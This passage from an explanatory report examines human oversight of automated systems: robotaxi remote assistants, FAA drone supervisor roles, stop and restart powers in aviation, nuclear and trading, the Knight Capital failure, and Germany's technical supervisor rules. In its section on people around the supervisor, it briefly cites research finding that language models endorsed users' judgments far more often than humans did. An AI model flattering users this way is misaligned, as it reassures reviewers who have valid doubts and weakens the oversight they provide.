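2. For each failure, estimate the time from the first sign to the harm. The first sign means the first thing that a person in the proposed role could see, which may come long after the fault began.
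3. Ask whether a person could notice and act within that time. The total has to include the time for the sign to reach the person, for them to notice it, understand it and decide, and for their action to take effect. The estimate should be for an ordinary person late in a shift.

If the total is comfortably shorter than the time available, the role is at least feasible. If it is longer, even a diligent supervisor can't do the job, and the employer needs an automatic safeguard, an earlier warning, a slower process or a different system. If the sign appears only across many cases, the job belongs to someone who is responsible for the whole operation.

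In Walter's case, a reviewer would have had time to catch the failure. The predicted stay was too short, and her medical notes from that month contradicted it. Even if the clearest of these notes appeared only three days before the cut-off, a reviewer who took an hour to read the file and another day to get an extension processed would have had more than a day left. Having someone decide each case was therefore a reasonable way to catch this failure, and anyone investigating why it didn't work should look at the reviewer's workload, authority and incentives.

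Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car travelling at 30 miles an hour, and a remote worker has the job of braking. The car's software predicts a collision 1.5 seconds ahead, as in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car. The car covers about 20 metres in that time, and it needs about 13 of those to stop, even if it brakes hard on a dry road. The remaining 7 metres leave just over half a second for everything that has to happen before the car starts braking.

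Network delay uses up most of that time. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of remote workers in the driverless-car industry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the robotaxi company Waymo puts the delay between its vehicles and its overseas workers at 250 milliseconds. If the signal takes as long to come back, the worker has about four hundredths of a second to see the pedestrian and brake. Waymo's figure for its workers in the United States is 150 milliseconds, which would leave about a quarter of a second. That is roughly a person's reaction time, with nothing left for thinking. Earlier detection would help, but the car's own software could use the extra time at least as well as the worker.

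A supervisor can't act in time here, so the only sensible choice is to have the vehicle do the braking. Some other robotaxi failures leave the supervisor more time. The times below are illustrative.

| Failure | First sign | Time before harm | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out | The sensors detect a person | About a second | The vehicle's own braking |
| The vehicle can't find a way past roadworks | It sends a request for help | Often minutes, if it has stopped somewhere safe | Someone who answers requests |
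| The software confidently misreads a road sign | Perhaps a complaint afterwards | None, the first time | Testing before deployment |
| Many vehicles misread the same sign | A pattern in the incident records | Days or weeks before the next incident | Someone who answers for the operation |

### Robotaxis: answering requests for help

In February 2026 Senator Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that run or develop driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's report, based on their answers, describes the workers whom the industry calls remote assistance operators. These operators help when a vehicle cannot proceed or its software cannot determine how to. They offer guidance, approve a plan or clarify what is happening on the road, but the driving system remains in control, and the operators generally don't steer,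 brake or accelerate.

Tesla is an exception. It told Markey that its remote workers can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. A worker who does this is partly a driver, and needs a better connection than someone who answers questions, as well as different skills.

Waymo's remote assistants only give advice, and the company says its driving system can reject their suggestions. Half of them work overseas, and Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some are in the Philippines. A separate event response team also supports the vehicles.

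Markey's most important finding for judging the role is probably that none of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants intervene. If a vehicle sends a request once a month, the assistant is a convenience, but if it sends one every few miles, the assistant's mistakes significantly affect the vehicle's safety record. The frequency also determines how busy each assistant is.

Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. At the other companies, all assistants have a US licence except a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability. No US federal standard covers these workers, whereas German law sets qualifications for the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle.

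Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox reported 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo argued that physical distance matters less than network quality. Markey's office replied that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic delay.

It is unclear how much these delays matter. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it also says that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Its warning that every millisecond counts would be correct if the assistants' job were to prevent collisions. When a stationary vehicle is waiting for permission to cross a line to get around a parked lorry, an extra tenth of a second is unlikely to matter unless the scene changes while the assistant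 is answering.

#### Whether the vehicle can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". If this were always true, a bad assistant could waste time but not hurt anyone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport incidents in the United States, has looked into a case involving a Waymo vehicle and a remote assistant. According to Senator Markey's office, the vehicle relied on incorrect information from the assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but it does not have the answers.

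One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that the assurance has exceptions. Exceptions are to be expected, because a vehicle sends a request when its software can't settle a question by itself. The software may well be able to reject advice to drive into a wall, because its sensors detect the wall clearly, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to the question it couldn't settle. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the request in this incident was a real query, and the output depended on the person.

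The companies' broader defence is that their technology can perform every driving task safely without remote help. Several added that a vehicle which loses contact with its assistant will usually pull over and wait. Markey's office objects that the vehicle may need help to reach a safe place. Each side could be right about different roads. Either way, the companies could make a wrong answer less likely by letting assistants reply that they can't tell, and by having the vehicle stay where it is when it gets that reply.

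When the report came out on 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was working on a bill. The bill would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and connection delays, and for reporting by the companies.

### Drones: answering for a whole operation

No federal rule sets out what a robotaxi company's remote assistants do, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, wants to define such roles in law for drones. In August 2025 it proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly at low altitude beyond the sight of the people responsible for them, for example to deliver packages, spray crops or survey land (FAA, 2025). Companies often do this now under waivers from rules that put a certificated remote pilot in charge of each flight, a role that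 Part 108 does not include.

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (short for "beyond visual line of sight"), two other people would replace the pilot. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security. The supervisor would make sure that flights meet the regulations and the aircraft's operating limits, and that everyone involved is properly trained. A flight coordinator would oversee the flights directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

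The proposal's preamble calls the operations supervisor "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft" (quoted by the drone news site DroneXL, 2025). The supervisor does not fly the aircraft and could hardly follow each flight, since a company with an ordinary delivery permit could have up to 100 active drones. But the supervisor can keep poorly trained coordinators off the job, turn down an unsuitable route, or ground a model that keeps failing, if the employer respects that authority.

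The flight coordinator is closer to the aircraft but has limited control over it. The proposal rules out designs in which the coordinator flies by hand with a stick, throttle or joystick. The coordinator may use buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as changing speed, altitude or heading. One coordinator could oversee several drones if the manufacturer's instructions allow it. According to DroneXL, a manufacturer could also, with the FAA's approval, design a drone that needs no coordinator, and nobody would have to monitor it in flight. It is uncertain how widely that exception would apply, because the fact sheet lists both positions as required for operators that hold a certificate, which do the riskier work.

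#### The case for making the company responsible

The FAA reasons that the pilot of a crewed aircraft can answer for the safety of a flight because the pilot controls it from on board. Nobody is on board a drone, and the industry increasingly relies on technology rather than human intervention to keep flights safe, so a pilot's certificate would test people for a job they no longer do. The FAA therefore proposes to move some responsibilities from individuals to the organisation that operates the drones. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), the organisation would have to develop training, keep detailed records and make sure its staff are qualified and fit for duty.

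A good argument for this is that the company chooses the aircraft, the routes and the number of coordinators on a shift, and can change all of these after an accident, while a coordinator with a few buttons can't. Holding the coordinator responsible as if they were a pilot would come close to creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

#### What pilots object to

Some critics want the certificate requirement restored. The Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, wants coordinators to hold the existing remote pilot certificate plus an additional rating. In its comment to the FAA, which DroneXL (2025) reported, it said that the coordinator functions much like a traditional pilot in command. It also pointed out that the dispatchers who help run airline flights from the ground need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while a drone company could devise its own minimal course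 for coordinators.

Transport unions also argue that many of a pilot's responsibilities remain with the person on the ground even though the aircraft is automated. They make this argument in Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025), a letter that endorses the comments of the main airline pilots' union. They ask for certification equivalent to that of commercial pilots and consider the proposed minimum of five hours' experience too low.

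Training companies and unions have an obvious interest in certificates. DroneUp, a drone company that would be free to hire people without them, has a less obvious interest, but it also opposes removing the remote pilot. It thinks that established roles have kept people accountable for decades and that "flight coordinator" is ambiguous.

DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a summary of the comments, reports that operators who now rely on skilled pilots object that the proposal removes human intervention as a safety backstop. The Pilot Institute gives the example of a drone that loses satellite navigation, which a coordinator without manual controls could not fly by hand.

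Whether a joystick would help depends on the same estimate of time. These drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, so one that loses its position near a building may hit the building within seconds. A practised pilot watching only that drone, with a good camera view and a fast link, might save it, but a coordinator who is watching ten drones and hasn't flown by hand for months probably wouldn't. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills applies almost unchanged. So the FAA may be right that manual control would be a poor backup for a large automated fleet, but each drone must then be able to handle a loss of navigation without help, and somebody has to check that it can. The objection is much stronger for a small operator with one pilot and one drone, who would have to give up a backup that works today.

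The final rule may differ from the proposal. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and had a statutory deadline of 7 December.

### Whether to use the system at all

Sometimes none of the four roles will work, but the employer may still appoint a supervisor because a law requires one or to reassure the public. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that policies on human oversight encourage such appointments.

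Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. The policies rest on the assumption that people can provide this oversight, but Green argues from the available research that people mostly can't perform the functions required of them. If so, requiring oversight fails to help and also makes a faulty or controversial tool look acceptable, because officials can say that a human has the last word. It also lets the agency and the vendor escape accountability for the harm the tool causes.

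Green would therefore require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that kind of decision at all and to show evidence that the oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Chiodo and colleagues share much of this worry. They write that a human in the loop can end up protecting the system instead of the public, and that a bad arrangement may be as harmful as none. But they mainly propose better design, which would involve the person more and match expectations to what people can do. On this view, past oversight may have worked poorly because people had weak roles, such as a reviewer who saw only one score and one button, and people with a larger part in the decision might do better.

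Green's proposal allows for that reply, since an agency with a better design could test it and present the results. Until the agency has that evidence, Green would keep the tool out of use, whereas a requirement for well-designed oversight would let the agency start using it and improve the supervisor's role as it learns. Testing first seems better where a mistake deprives somebody of liberty or medical care, but less obviously so where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

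A different reply is that refusing the tool has drawbacks too. Officials who decide without an algorithm are also biased, tired and inconsistent, so an agency should compare decisions made with the tool and its supervisor to the ones people make now, not to perfect ones. The agency's justification should include this comparison, but the reply gives little reason to skip the justification.

An agency that already wants a tool will probably write a favourable case for it, and the tool may well get worse after approval. These objections are reasons to have someone outside the agency check the case, and to keep a person responsible for the operation afterwards, with the power to withdraw the tool.

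Green wrote about governments, but a private insurer could take the same steps. Before using nH Predict on patients, it could have taken several hundred old files, added predictions known to be too short, and counted how many its medical directors corrected. If the directors had missed most of them, the insurer would have known that a medical director's signature was not enough to protect someone like Frances Walter.

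## Giving the supervisor authority to overrule and stop

A medical director who caught the planted errors in that test would still need the authority to act on real ones. That authority consists of at least seven separate powers, and having one doesn't guarantee having the others.

Each power is usable only if the control works, the supervisor can use it without asking permission first, and nobody punishes a reasonable mistake.

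| Power | A working control | No prior permission | No penalty for a reasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The system can't launch without the supervisor's release | Nobody else can release it over their refusal | A needless delay doesn't count against them |
| Change one output | The new answer reaches the letter, payment or machine | The change takes effect without a countersignature | Colleagues discuss a doubtful change instead of recording it as an error |
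| Stop the system | Someone has tested the stop recently, under realistic load | The supervisor can stop first and report afterwards | The company accepts some false alarms |
| Keep it stopped | The system stays off until a named person restarts it | A restart needs the supervisor's agreement, or evidence that the fault has gone | Lost output doesn't reduce their pay or rating |
| Depart from procedure in an emergency | Another way of working exists, such as manual control | The rules grant the exception in advance | Reviewers judge the choice by what the supervisor knew at the time |
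| Call for help | Somebody qualified answers at any hour | The supervisor can call before knowing what is wrong | Nobody complains about an unnecessary call |
| Reach someone who can change the system | A named engineer has to reply by a deadline | The report needn't go through the supervisor's manager | A mistaken report has no consequences |

Managers can still review what the supervisor did, but only afterwards. The supervisor also needs the power to keep a system stopped, which is probably the easiest power to forget. If a colleague with a deadline restarts the system ten minutes after the supervisor halts it, the stop achieves little. But this power needs limits, because otherwise one stubborn person could close a business. A sensible compromise is to let someone else order a restart only after seeing evidence that the fault is gone, and to make that person sign for the decision.

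Aviation, nuclear power and finance have all had to decide who holds these powers, and their regulators have written many of the answers down.

### Pilots and dispatchers

The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may also break any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires. The pilot has to explain this in writing only if the Federal Aviation Administration asks. Because the regulation gives permission in advance, the pilot doesn't have to ask before acting.

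Airline pilots share some of their authority with a dispatcher, who follows the flight's progress from the ground. According to the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the two are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can keep the aircraft on the ground. The dispatcher must also cancel or replan a flight if either thinks it can't continue safely.

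That last duty does not let a dispatcher overrule a pilot in the air. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2010) explained that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the pilot's decision. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must tell the pilot, find out what the pilot decides, and record the decision. The dispatcher may declare an emergency and act alone only when they can't reach the pilot.

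This difference between the ground and the air makes sense because an aircraft at the gate is usually safe where it is, so one person's doubt is enough reason to wait. An aircraft in flight has to go somewhere, and the pilot generally knows more about its condition. The regulations even let a pilot continue with a known unsafe condition if the pilot judges that doing so is safer than not continuing.

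A company with an automated system could adopt the same arrangement. Two people would have to agree before a launch. Once the system was running, one named person would decide, and a written rule would set out when the other should act alone. Without a named decision-maker and a written rule, two people who share responsibility could end up arguing while the system kept running.

The dispatcher's authority also depends on being able to reach the aircraft. The FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), a proposed rule that Congress required, would keep dispatchers in their airline's dispatch centre unless an emergency made the centre unusable. A few airlines used remote dispatching during the pandemic, and none does now. The FAA knows of no accidents linked to it, so the rule's safety benefit is uncertain. For temporary sites, the FAA advises airlines to consider secure internet access,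 proper communication equipment and freedom from distractions, which anyone supervising a machine from a distance also needs.

### Emergency powers in a nuclear plant

The licence of a US nuclear plant includes technical specifications, which prescribe what operators must do when the plant no longer meets certain conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows a plant to depart from the specifications in an emergency. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, the action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that offers adequate or equivalent protection can be "immediately apparent". Operators therefore only have to show that no such alternative was apparent at the time, even if one existed.

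Unlike a pilot, an ordinary reactor operator needs approval from at least a licensed senior operator before departing from the licence. Getting approval needn't take long, because a senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. An employer who wants a second opinion before a supervisor does something drastic should also make sure the person giving it is on the same shift and within earshot.

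According to the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed clarification, the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve such a departure. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template had required the plant's emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, which the NRC considered acceptable but optional.

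The template seems safer when there are a few minutes to spare, because an executive may not understand what the proposed action would do to the reactor. But a second approval takes time, and the emergency director may know things that the control room doesn't, such as how far an evacuation has got. Employers could reasonably choose either arrangement for an automated system, but they should choose in advance, or the supervisor may lose authority as soon as an executive joins the call.

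The NRC's rules also restrict restarting a plant after a shutdown. Plants that follow a particular set of earthquake engineering criteria must shut down in the circumstances those criteria specify. Before restarting, the company must demonstrate to the NRC that the features needed for safe operation have suffered no functional damage. A supervisor of any dangerous system would want the same burden of proof on whoever wants to restart it.

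For newer reactor projects, the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* keeps the emergency power and adds a rule about refusing instructions. A plant may adjust its output to follow demand from the grid only if something can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. That can be an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system, so the rule doesn't require a person to hold the power to refuse.

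### Kill functions in trading

In algorithmic trading, software decides when to send orders to an exchange. A faulty program can send thousands before anyone notices, so a trading firm may have only seconds to stop it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they use. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, considers this essential to risk management (*Kill functionality*, 2017).

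The kill function cannot undo trades that have already happened, and cancelling existing orders does not necessarily prevent the algorithm from sending new ones. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements that let the firm shut down the algorithm or trading system without creating disorder in the market.

Two people watch the trading in real time. One is the trader in charge of the algorithm, and the other works in risk control, does not report to that trader, and can challenge them. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. These rules address how to reach someone with authority at 2 a.m. much more directly than anything in the AI Act's oversight articles.

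The rules for trading firms don't fully settle who may stop an automated system. Compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who does. Each firm writes its own policy on when to use it, so a firm could probably comply while reserving the decision for its head of trading, provided that the compliance officer could always reach that person. Monitoring staff must "initiate remedial action where necessary", but this doesn't clearly mean that a junior analyst may stop everything and explain later.

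The regulation is firmer about restarting. After an algorithm has applied its strategy a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The shutdown is automatic because it has to be fast, but a person decides when it is safe to resume.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the rule requires a broker with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The rule focuses on automatic limits and supervisory procedures and does not designate a particular person to shut the system down.

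### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC brought its first enforcement action under the market access rule against Knight after the firm's software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's trouble began in late July 2012, when it installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. A technician missed one server. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The missed server still contained a disused function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved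 the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of the emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

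When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders repeatedly. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, so the person watching had to know them. The screen produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and had no link to the software that sent the orders. It also became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account combined positions from several sources, which made it harder to find where this one was coming from.

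The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of the malfunction. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) announced.

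The SEC's order doesn't identify anyone whose job was to disconnect SMARS. Senior staff could see the position growing, but they couldn't stop anything from the screen that showed it. The technology staff evidently had access to the servers, since they were changing the code on them, but they had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. The SEC did not find that a manager had forbidden them to stop it. They seem to have treated the problem as a fault to repair, and kept looking for the fault while the losses grew.

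A written rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would probably have saved most of the money. An automatic limit might have saved even more. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. The EU's limit on repeated executions is aimed at this kind of failure. A kill function that only cancelled existing orders would have helped less, because SMARS would have kept sending new ones.

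Disconnecting SMARS at 9:35 is easier to recommend in hindsight. The system usually accounted for at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted many legitimate orders, perhaps because of a mistake on an unreliable screen. Acting before the market opened would have been less disruptive, because staff could have repaired the eighth server or left it out. That required someone whose job was to read the emails and who had the power to refuse to start the system.

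### Whether people use the power to stop

Knight's staff had no instructions to stop, but workers elsewhere have clear written permission to do so and still don't use it. Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14 of the AI Act, summarised by Leiden University (2026), groups the requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. The overseer's environment can greatly weaken their authority.

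A manager can weaken a supervisor's authority just by making a suggestion. According to an FAA advisory circular, the National Transportation Safety Board wanted airlines to stop suggesting that pilots continue a flight to stay on schedule. A pilot who hears such a suggestion still has final authority, but now knows what the company would prefer.

Junior people have more reason to worry. Many industries have "stop-work authority" policies, which allow any worker to halt a job that seems unsafe. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, workers may not use this authority because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated, or face pressure from colleagues who have always done the work that way. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. The Platform Work Directive's protection from dismissal would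 help with the most serious retaliation, but no law can stop a manager from showing disapproval in small ways.

In IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect*, a construction safety manager who had proposed a stop-work policy about ten years earlier couldn't recall anyone stopping work. It would be surprising if ten years of building work never gave anyone a good reason to stop, although this is one man's memory and a site might in principle never need a stop.

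Better evidence comes from research on how workers decide whether to stop work. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that the decision depends on the context as well as on the individual's willingness. Focus group participants mentioned job security, experience, fear of how others would respond, and whether colleagues found them credible. Formal policies helped because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping.

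*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports a three-month study of a water company in which the lead researcher rode along with six repair crews, ten people in all. The crews stopped work often. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half of their jobs to another crew, and on more than half of the days observed, somebody stopped at least one job. They called the scheduling office, explained what the job needed, and moved on. They didn't regard this as brave, or even as a safety decision.

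Stopping was easy because the crews didn't have to justify it and a better-equipped crew could usually finish the job. One operator said people took you seriously if you stopped because you felt unsafe. Stopping was harder when customers had no water, when the crew had already dug a hole that might endanger the public, or when no replacement crew was available.

The formal procedures had much less effect. Nearly every crew said that their safety checklists contained items that were impossible to meet, and that stopping would achieve nothing because the next crew would face the same items. The researcher saw only one job stop because of a checklist requirement. The job was inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer, and the operator decided to stop without opening the checklist.

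These results call for some caution because Havinga and colleagues studied only one company and counted every unfinished job as stopped, including those that needed a bigger digger or would have run past the end of a shift. A worker who readily hands over a job because the right tools are missing may still keep quiet when a manager wants it finished. The crews also weren't supervising automated systems. Still, the study's suggestion that employers should provide another way to get the work done seems right, and it is easy to apply to automated systems. A claims reviewer is more likely to set aside a suspicious prediction if a button sends the case to a specialist and payments continue in the meantime. If the only alternative to signing off on the prediction is an angry phone call about an unpaid nursing home, the reviewer has a strong reason to sign.

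Havinga and colleagues also warn that a written policy allowing people to stop work may in practice oblige them to do so. After an accident, the company can then blame the worker who didn't stop. An employer who adds a stop button without fixing the schedule may protect itself from blame without making the work safer.

#### The people around the supervisor

The theory in *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) fits the water company well. Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people: among the professionals who use the system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. Article 14 and much of the research on oversight concentrate instead on the relationship between an AI system and the person assigned to it.

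Banks draws on research suggesting that professionals such as radiologists, police officers and traders develop expertise by working with others. A reviewer who is unsure about a prediction may need a colleague to confirm that it looks wrong. Banks worries that AI will make such conversations rarer, because a precise score or a fluent answer gives people less reason to ask. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did. A reviewer who takes doubts to a chatbot may be reassured and never raise them with anyone.

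Overriding faulty outputs does not repair the system, so users need to be able to work with the developers who can. Banks draws on research describing professionals who help to choose and correct the data, monitor models alongside technologists, and adapt the models to the values of their profession. This role is much larger than reporting faults, which is a good reason to give supervisors a named engineer to contact instead of an anonymous inbox.

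Banks's account is a theory and doesn't measure whether better relationships lead to better overrides. Relationships can also make people less willing to object, as happened with the workers who gave in to their colleagues. The European trading rules deal with this by saying that the risk monitor must not report to the trader, though compliance staff must still be in continuous contact with people who understand the algorithms in detail. An employer could do the same for any system by having the supervisor talk to the developers every week and having someone other than the developers' manager write the supervisor's appraisal.

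### When stopping does harm

Stopping is often unsafe, so employers can't just give everyone a stop button and tell them to use it freely. The NRC sometimes declines to enforce a licence condition because compliance would cause an unnecessary change in a reactor's operation, or a shutdown, "without a corresponding health and safety benefit". A water crew that walks away from an open hole leaves a hazard. A trading firm that suddenly leaves the market may unsettle prices, and a driverless car that halts in the wrong place can block an ambulance. Hasty repairs can also do harm, as when Knight's technicians made their problem worse by removing code that worked.

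A simple calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, F the cost of a needless stop, and M the extra harm from waiting when the fault is real. If it is real, someone will have to stop the system sooner or later anyway, so the disruption counts only against a needless stop. Stopping now has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Stopping is therefore better when

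p > F / (F + M).

Waiting another ten minutes would have cost Knight about $102 million if the losses built up evenly. The other figures in the table are illustrative.

| Decision | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of waiting if the fault is real | Stop if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect Knight's router for ten minutes | $1 million | $102 million | 1% |
| The same, with a more disruptive stop | $10 million | $102 million | 9% |
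| Halt a whole robotaxi fleet for an hour because some cars may be taking needlessly long routes | $200,000 | $20,000 | 91% |
| Halt only the cars in the affected district | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% |

Knight's staff should have disconnected SMARS even if they were 90% sure that the screen was wrong. This would hold even if a needless stop cost ten times as much, since that would only raise the threshold for stopping to a 9% chance that the screen was right. The robotaxi company, by contrast, should wait until it is almost certain that something is wrong, unless it can stop only the affected cars. Partial stops are therefore worth building, because they reduce the harm of a false alarm enough that a supervisor can act on a suspicion.

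A low threshold still causes many false stops. If 1% of Knight's alarms were real, 100 alarms would lead to 99 needless stops costing $99 million and one necessary stop saving $102 million. Stopping every time would barely be worth it, and the staff would probably have stopped believing the alarms by the twentieth false one. Where there is time, a quick check before stopping could be very useful. At Knight, reading one of the emails before 9:30 would have taken almost no effort.

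These costs fall on the company, and the supervisor may face very different consequences. If a supervisor is reprimanded for a needless stop, while everyone blames the software for a missed fault, the supervisor will want to be nearly certain of a fault before stopping the system, even when the company would be better off stopping at a 1% chance of one.

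## Training and qualifying the supervisor

Whatever the threshold for stopping a system, the supervisor has to judge whether a suspicion meets it. To do that, they need to know the work, know how this particular system fails, and have practice taking over from it. Someone hired for their knowledge of the work may lack the other two.

A doctor who reviews insurance claims with a tool like nH Predict has to know what the tool compares, what it ignores and which patients it has misjudged before. Medical school doesn't teach this, and a software update can make it out of date. The doctor already knows how a broken shoulder heals and has probably learned to notice other doctors' mistakes, which tend to leave traces, such as a thin file or a hesitant note. The tool leaves no such traces, because it can print "16.6 days" for a patient who resembles nobody in its database just as it can for one who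 resembles thousands. The reviewer can't tell these patients apart without that knowledge of the tool.

Taking over from an automated system is a separate skill from understanding it. Knight Capital's technicians presumably knew their servers well, but they can't have rehearsed disconnecting the faulty program, because Knight had no procedure for it. Even in slow office work, a reviewer who has never granted an extension against the tool's advice may not find out until the office is about to close that the form needs a code they don't have.

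Understanding the system doesn't teach a supervisor the work either. For example, an engineer who can list every weakness of nH Predict still can't tell whether an 85-year-old is ready to go home.

### Germany's technical supervisor

American robotaxi companies set their own standards for remote assistants, and the FAA's Part 108 proposal would not require a pilot certificate. Germany sets the qualifications by law. Every driverless vehicle there needs a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, a natural person who can remotely switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres.

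The role comes from a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act. In the bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government gave the supervisor four duties:

- release an alternative manoeuvre once the vehicle has proposed one and supplied enough data to judge the situation;
- deactivate the driving system immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary;
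- assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures that road safety requires;
- contact the passengers immediately, and make the scene safe, when the vehicle puts itself into a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere as safe as possible.

Nobody has to watch the vehicle continuously. The supervisor mainly answers requests, as Waymo's assistants do, and the vehicle must not carry out an instruction that would endanger people. But the supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time.

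Section 14 of the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the German ordinance on driverless vehicles, last amended in May 2026, sets out the qualifications. A supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering. They must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and hold a driving licence of the matching class. To show that they are reliable, they must submit a certificate of conduct and extracts from the official registers of drivers. More than three penalty points disqualify them.

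The supervisor can use helpers if the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that operates it) agrees. Helpers don't need an engineering qualification, but they need at least three years' experience working in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer has to train them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and in any important changes to it. The training ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated faults, and the supervisor records that they passed. A helper who releases manoeuvres or drives the vehicle manually also needs the matching licence.

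Under Section 14, the supervisor must also investigate what triggered a minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary, and record the result, before ending the condition. If a defect caused the stop, a human must drive the vehicle manually until someone has properly repaired the defect. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

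The keeper has some incentive to meet these requirements because the permit depends on them. The keeper must appoint a qualified person and provide suitable rooms and computer systems. The authority approves an operating area only if the staff are qualified. It is informed of every change of personnel and must withdraw its approval if the staff no longer meet the conditions. A company that lost its only qualified supervisor could therefore lose the right to operate.

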